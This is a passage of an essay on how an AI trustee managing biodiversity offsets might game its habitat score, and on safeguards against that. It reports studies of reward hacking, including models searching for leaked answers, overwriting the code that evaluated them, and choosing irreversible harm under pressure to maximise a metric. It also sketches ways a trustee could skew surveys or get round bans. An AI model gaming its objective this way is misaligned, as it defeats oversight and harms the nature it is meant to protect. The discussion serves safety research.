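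Researchers could test whether sellers are exploiting the score by comparing the sites on offer before and after the trustee publishes its rule. If each unit brings as much wildlife as before, sellers are not exploiting the score.

### A trustee that does not want to save money

Many of these examples involve people trying to save or make money. An AI trustee would want neither, which removes some temptations, but it would still be tempted to promise a pond and never dig it if the score counted the pond before it was dug.

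A trustee with a fixed budget has many of the same incentives as a developer, even though no one profits from its savings. A developer wants a given number of units at the lowest cost, and the trustee wants the most units for a given cost, so both prefer the projects with the most units per pound. If the trustee spends money on calcareous grassland, it has less to spend on ordinary meadow, which yields more units per pound, so choosing the rarer habitat lowers its score.

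The trustee may exploit loopholes more than a developer does, because its objective has no upper limit. A developer stops buying units once it reaches a 10% gain, while an agent told to maximise units would keep looking for loopholes.

### An advocate that understands the intent

A better objection is that the Lake Malawi agent and CAPTAIN worked only from the numbers they were given, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about ecology and conservation. If its score favoured buildings over forest, it could recognise that nobody trying to protect nature would want that, and refuse or ask for new instructions.

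Few experiments are relevant to this. In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) gave a language model ecological data about Portugal's Tagus Estuary and instructed it to put nature's interests first. Participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus with advice from either this assistant or one that put people's interests first. The nature-centred assistant did not significantly change their final choices, but it led them to reflect more on the environment when explaining them.

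The experiment is modest evidence that a language model can represent an estuary's interests well enough to affect how people reason. It found no effect on their decisions, which may mean that there was none or that it was too small to detect. The assistant only gave advice and had no score to raise or money to spend, so the experiment can't show whether it would have protected the estuary when doing so lowered its score.

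People may also find such advocates unconvincing. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* describes a workshop in which 15 researchers questioned an AI that spoke as a koala about bushfires. Several thought it better suited to education than advocacy, which they felt would require it to challenge people's assumptions. They asked how anyone could check its claims, and whether one koala could speak for a whole population, let alone other species. According to *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), researchers usually judge AI representatives for people against those people's own stated preferences. An AI that represents an estuary can't be tested this way, because an estuary can't state preferences.

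Northen and Wang (2026) ran the closest test of the objection in *Beyond the greenwash*. They gave language models decisions in which one option irreversibly harmed people, nature or the AI system itself for a short-term gain, and another benefited everyone. Keeping the decisions the same, they then added pressure in six steps, one of which told the model to treat a single metric as its only objective. Under the heaviest pressure, the instructions combined such demands.

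Models generally gave the pro-environment answer to obvious dilemmas. But under pressure, an open model with about 30 billion parameters chose the irreversible harm in roughly 25% of cases, averaged over the six steps. When the researchers told it to talk about sustainability but let business results decide, the figure rose to 97%. Versions with extra training on examples of mutual benefit averaged between 0.4% and 9% without that instruction. With the instruction, the most robust version reached only 7%.

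These results partly support the objection. In a wider comparison of 21 models, the best ones gave way so rarely that the test could no longer be used to rank them. But every question offered a clearly harmful option and a better one. A trustee pursuing a habitat score would seldom face such a choice. It would make thousands of small, reasonable-looking decisions about meadows, surveys and prices. Northen and Wang also work for a company that develops the extra training, and they keep the test questions private to stop models from learning them.

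Evidence from programming is less reassuring. AI companies often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests, a proxy for working software. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models hard programming problems after removing every way the answer could leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then in increasingly obscure parts of the computer. A model that can write complex software can presumably infer that its user wanted it to solve the problem, not copy the answer. Gui attributes the behaviour to shortcuts that models learned in training environments where the answers were available.

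Not all models behave this way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in its tasks at rates from 0%, for two Claude models, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These are not the newest models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests or concluding that larger models cheat more. It does point to a useful comparison within one model family, between DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, which had the 13.9% rate.

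If that comparison holds more widely, it matters a great deal whether a trustee is given its score in instructions or trained on it. A language model that reads the score in its instructions may treat it as one consideration among many and detect when it gives an absurd answer. A model trained for months to raise the score may have learned to exploit it, however well it can explain ecology. This habit may not carry over from coding to nature, where scores take years to arrive rather than seconds. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of model the same district, budget and habitat metric with known flaws, then asking ecologists to judge the plans without seeing their scores.

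## Safeguards for a trustee's objective

The ideal safeguard would be a score that nobody could raise without helping nature. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. England's metric fails this test because clearing thistles and bare ground can raise a meadow's score while leaving the meadow with fewer insects. Every nature score now in use probably fails the test in some cases, so practical safeguards are meant to limit the damage from using a flawed score.

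### Counting from a fixed starting point

An objective can count gains from the land's measured condition on the day the trustee takes over. The trustee then has nothing to gain from pessimistic forecasts. The evidence for this safeguard comes mostly from the failure of the alternative in Australia, where offsets counted gains against forecasts of clearing that were far too high.

A goal called "net gain" can still allow nature to decline. Simmonds, von Hase and colleagues, in *Aligning ecological compensation policies with the Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework*, give the example of the International Finance Corporation, which lends to businesses in developing countries. It asks clients who damage critical habitat for a net gain, but under some conditions it counts avoided losses as the gain. A client could therefore meet the requirement while the habitat shrank.

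A trustee measured against a fixed starting point gets no credit for protection. Near the Ambatovy mine, such a trustee would have planted trees on bare land while farmers cleared the rainforest. Maron and colleagues recommend limiting avoided-loss offsets rather than banning them, and requiring a justification for each forecast of loss. A trustee could have a separate budget for protection, and an outside body could set the forecasts based on recent clearing on similar land.

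### Putting some places out of reach

Some habitats are so hard to replace that no gain elsewhere makes up for losing them. Mozambican law identifies species and habitats for which developers may not use offsets, and treats damage to them as a "fatal flaw" in a project. Simmonds and colleagues suggest deciding what else to refuse by asking whether the habitat can recover, whether anyone knows how to restore it, how long that would take, and whether the land, money and consent are available.

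For an AI trustee, a no-trade list is a hard constraint that forbids an action regardless of its effect on the score. It is a good safeguard against extremal Goodhart because it still holds in the unusual cases where the score is most misleading. The Lake Malawi agent could not alter wetland, so no price could have led it to drain a marsh. But a constraint can fail if its limit is too loose, as in the same simulation, where the water safeguard never took effect.

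A list protects only what is on it. Victoria had no habitat maps for a quarter of its threatened species, so a list based on its maps would have had large gaps. A ban on destroying a fen also doesn't stop the fen from drying out while the trustee spends its money elsewhere, and the trustee might get round the ban by paying a farmer whose drains empty the fen. Constraints are safest where the trustee cannot override them, for instance in a legal covenant on the land or a bank account that needs a person's signature.

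### A target for each habitat

Like-for-like rules, such as England's for high-distinctiveness habitats, are less strict than a ban. They stop developers from replacing habitats that are slow and difficult to create with quick, easy ones, but they also reduce the number of sellers and make credits more expensive. Their effect depends on how broadly officials define "like", because two marshes in the same category can contain different species.

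A trustee that only buys and improves land isn't replacing anything, so a like-for-like rule would not affect it. Target-based compensation is more useful. A government sets a target for each habitat or species, and the compensation for a loss depends on how far that habitat or species is from its target. Suppose a government wants to double a habitat from 2,000 hectares to 4,000. A developer who clears one hectare destroys a two-thousandth of what exists, and so has to create a two-thousandth of the target, which is two hectares. If the target were five times the existing habitat, the developer would have to create five hectares.

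Most existing ratios have no such reasoning behind them. Simmonds and colleagues describe England's 10% net gain requirement as arbitrary. Queensland required five new koala habitat trees for each one felled, then cut the number to three in 2014 with no apparent scientific justification. When Simmonds and colleagues wrote, before governments adopted the 2022 global framework, they knew of no net gain policy whose gains were absolute, tied to a target and feasible. Mozambique and Australia's Northern Territory were starting to adopt the approach, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice.

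A trustee's objective could use the same targets by giving more credit for habitats that are far below target and none for those that have reached it. The hundredth ordinary meadow might then earn less than the first hectare of chalk grassland, which counters the incentive to choose cheap habitat. But people who benefit from low targets will lobby for them. Manheim also warns that targets make people complacent, since nobody has a reason to go further after reaching one. And if the target is measured in hectares, the trustee still gets credit for a meadow without insects.

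### Paying for results that somebody else has checked

Many offset schemes award credit for a plan. Maron and colleagues recommend relying more on verified gains, as American regulators partly do when they hold back some of a wetland bank's credits until the site meets its standards. If a trustee's score counted a new pond only after surveyors had found it, the trustee would have no reason to promise a pond and never dig it. The trustee could also wait longer for credit than a bank can, because it has a budget and doesn't need to sell credits to cover its costs.

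A wood takes decades to mature, so a trustee that must wait for credit and is under pressure to show results would plant meadows instead. Credit for intermediate stages would help, but each stage needs its own proxy. Crediting observed results also gives the trustee a stronger reason to influence the observations.

The trustee should therefore not choose or pay its assessors. A regulator could assign them at random from a pool and pay them a fixed fee. Conflicts of interest in existing schemes are well documented, but it is less clear how much scores would change if somebody else paid. Independent assessors also make honest mistakes, as the English ecologists did when they judged photographs. Checking is expensive too, and Maron and colleagues report that monitoring and enforcement already make up a substantial part of the cost of offsets. They also want public registers, although missing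 files and inconsistent data limit the usefulness of the American one.

Even a perfect survey can't show whether a gain would have happened anyway. To find out, someone has to compare the trustee's land with similar land it doesn't manage, as researchers did for American wetland banks and Victoria's offsets. These comparisons take years, and by then a developer may have destroyed the habitat the gain was supposed to replace.

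A trustee could make the comparison much more reliable by letting a lottery decide which parcels it buys. It might nominate 200 parcels, from which a regulator randomly draws 100 for it to buy. The other 100 would form a control group that differs from the purchased parcels only by chance, which avoids the self-selection that complicated the Victorian study. The drawback is that the trustee would not get some of the parcels it most wanted.

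### Making the score harder to game

Manheim's paper on metrics offers several further strategies. Its examples come mainly from schools, universities and businesses, so the case for applying these strategies to nature is based more on reasoning than on evidence.

One safeguard is to use several measures. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art adds nothing to it, and even a crude measure of art reduces the pressure to drop the subject. Similarly, in the restoration version of CAPTAIN, far more species improved once biodiversity had any weight at all. Extra measures don't help if the same trick raises all of them. For example, counting birds, bats and moths would add little protection if the trustee controlled every sensor. Extra measures also make the score more complicated, and combining them into a single total can hide losses, as the habitat hectare does.

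Another strategy is to keep the measures secret, as examiners do with their questions. People eventually work out what counts, so a secret measure works best when officials use it once and then change it. Manheim also suggests drawing measures or their weights at random, and expects this to make gaming harder and less rewarding. That may be true for people who dislike risk, but not for an agent that maximises its average score. If officials toss a coin each year to decide whether to count birds or beetles, the agent's best plan is the same as if each always made up half the score. Surveying two groups drawn at random from twenty would still give the agent much the same incentive as surveying all twenty, for about a tenth of the cost.

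Officials could also wait until the work is finished before deciding how to judge it, so that they can ignore any measure the trustee has plainly distorted. They could abuse this much discretion, so Manheim suggests restricting the choice to dropping or reweighting items on a list agreed beforehand, and having an uninvolved third party make it.

All three strategies are hard on people who have to comply. A farmer who must spend ten years creating a fen needs to know what will count, and a developer can't price a project whose obligations depend on a lottery. Manheim notes that public authorities have an especially heavy duty to be fair. An AI trustee has no savings at stake, so officials could give farmers clear contracts but hide from the trustee which wildlife surveys will determine its score, though a capable trustee may guess.

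### Treating the score as a clue

The safeguards so far change the score or the rules around it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, change how the agent interprets it. Their agent treats the score as evidence about what its designer wanted, and takes account of the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that:

probability of choosing this score, given the true goal ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the score produces in those situations)

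The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is higher for a more reliable designer. The agent works backwards from this assumption to find the range of goals that could explain the score.

Suppose a designer writes a score that rewards trees and tests it only on farmland, where more trees usually mean more wildlife. The trustee must then decide whether to plant trees on an open peat bog. The designer would have written the same score for farmland whether or not they valued bogs, so the trustee can't tell whether they did. It judges each plan by the plausible goal under which that plan does worst, and leaves the bog unplanted. Averaging over the goals would not make it cautious, because the average is just another fixed score.

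Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer had forgotten that lava might exist, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that took the score literally often drove into the lava, while those that treated the score as evidence of what the designer wanted did so far less often. The method still helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, although it did worse when the score relied on software that sorted terrain into known types.

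Grid worlds are much simpler than landscapes. A cautious agent also avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so the trustee in the example would leave a drained bog unrestored. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be key to solving this. Their method assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern, whereas the errors in offset scores often favour developers. Most seriously for nature, the method recovers what the designer wanted, so if a ministry wrote its score to get houses approved cheaply, a trustee that understood the ministry perfectly would pursue that goal.

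### Optimising less

A different approach is to make the agent pursue its score less hard. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantiliser. It ranks the options by score and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from the whole list. This limits the expected harm to ten times that of the random draw, whereas always picking the top option sets no such limit.

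The guarantee depends on a list in which harmful options are rare. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a list would come from. A trustee might use a set of plans by experienced land managers. A list of parcels that landowners offer for sale is less trustworthy, because sellers who know how parcels are scored can fill its top tenth with overrated land.

Marklund and colleagues argue for limited capability on similar grounds. The limited agent in their proof weighs its score against the distance from some safe starting behaviour:

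strength × expected score − distance from the starting behaviour

The proof does not show how to find the right strength. In practice, developers keep a model close to an earlier version of itself or stop its training early. Both methods also make the agent less likely to find a good new plan. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the objective as the agent works, through feedback and questions. For a trustee acting on nature's behalf, ecologists would have to give the feedback and answer the questions.

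*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything it plans. It also describes short-sighted training, in which developers ignore results beyond a set time and rely on an overseer's approval instead. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who found that this can stop language-model agents from learning to game a reward over several steps. A trustee trained this way would have little reason to seek a sham planning permission now so that it could later claim credit for preventing the development. However, it would be only as far-sighted as the ecologists who approved its plans.

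Developers who do train a trustee on a score may be able to reduce the chance that it learns to game the score. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that collects a model's answers to instructions that discourage cheating, then trains the model as if the instructions had allowed cheating. In tests, this prevented models from learning tricks such as overwriting the code that evaluated them. The tests used chat and coding tasks, so it is unknown whether the method would help with decisions about land.

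### Ten parcels out of a thousand

A made-up example shows how some of these safeguards combine. A trustee can buy ten of 1,000 equally priced parcels and plant them with trees, replacing whatever grows there now. Eight of the 1,000 are ancient fens. The score records them as poor, wet pasture and predicts large gains from planting, so they rank first to eighth.

Suppose planting a fen does 20 points of real harm, and planting farmland does 2 points of good on average, 5 on a parcel in the top tenth and 6 on the very top parcel.

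| How the trustee chooses | Fens planted, on average | Real benefit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 8 | −148 |
| Ten at random from all 1,000 | 0.08 | +18 |
| Ten at random from the top 100 | 0.8 | +30 |
| Ten highest scores, with six fens off limits | 2 | +8 |
| Ten at random from the top 100, with six fens off limits | 0.2 | +45 |
| Ten highest scores, with all eight fens off limits | 0 | +60 |
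| Ten at random from the top 100, with all eight fens off limits | 0 | +50 |

Choosing at random from the top tenth produces a modest gain instead of a disaster, and it has about a 42% chance of avoiding the fens altogether. If the no-trade list is complete, the trustee does best by taking the highest scores, and random choice yields 10 points less. If the list misses just two fens, random choice yields 37 points more. Since nobody can be sure that a list is complete, giving up 10 points to guard against omissions seems reasonable.

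These results depend on how many of the top 100 parcels are fens. If half were, a random draw of ten parcels would still plant about five fens. Repetition also weakens the protection. A trustee that draws ten parcels a year from the same top 100 will have planted all eight fens within ten years. Randomness gives people time to notice the first dead fen and correct the score. The undrawn parcels in the top 100 also serve as a control group, showing what would have happened without the planting.

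### The case for keeping a number

Despite these problems, replacing the score with an instruction to look after nature could make the trustee's failures harder to detect. Maron and colleagues argue against the equivalent change for offsets, whose definite goals make failure easy to see. They fear that companies will replace offsets with vaguer contributions to nature, which would make shortfalls harder to prove. Researchers could calculate the 146-year wait in New South Wales and the missing acres of American wetland only because the governments had set goals that someone could check.

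Manheim is more willing to give up measurement, and thinks a mediocre system introduced too early is often far worse than none. But Manheim also distinguishes measuring something from rewarding it. A driver can rarely tell what is wrong from a strange engine noise, but the noise is a good reason to look. A trustee could likewise publish its habitat areas, condition scores and species counts for people to investigate, but receive no reward for raising them.

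That separation is hard to maintain. Manheim describes a British reading test that began as a way to identify children who needed help and soon became a way to grade schools. If officials renewed a trustee's contract whenever its figures rose, the figures would become a target again. Outsiders could still dispute them, though. If a trustee promised 40 hectares of fen and reported 25, a neighbour could ask about the other 15 or go and check the 25. The neighbour would have very little to check if the trustee reported only that it had acted in nature's best interests.
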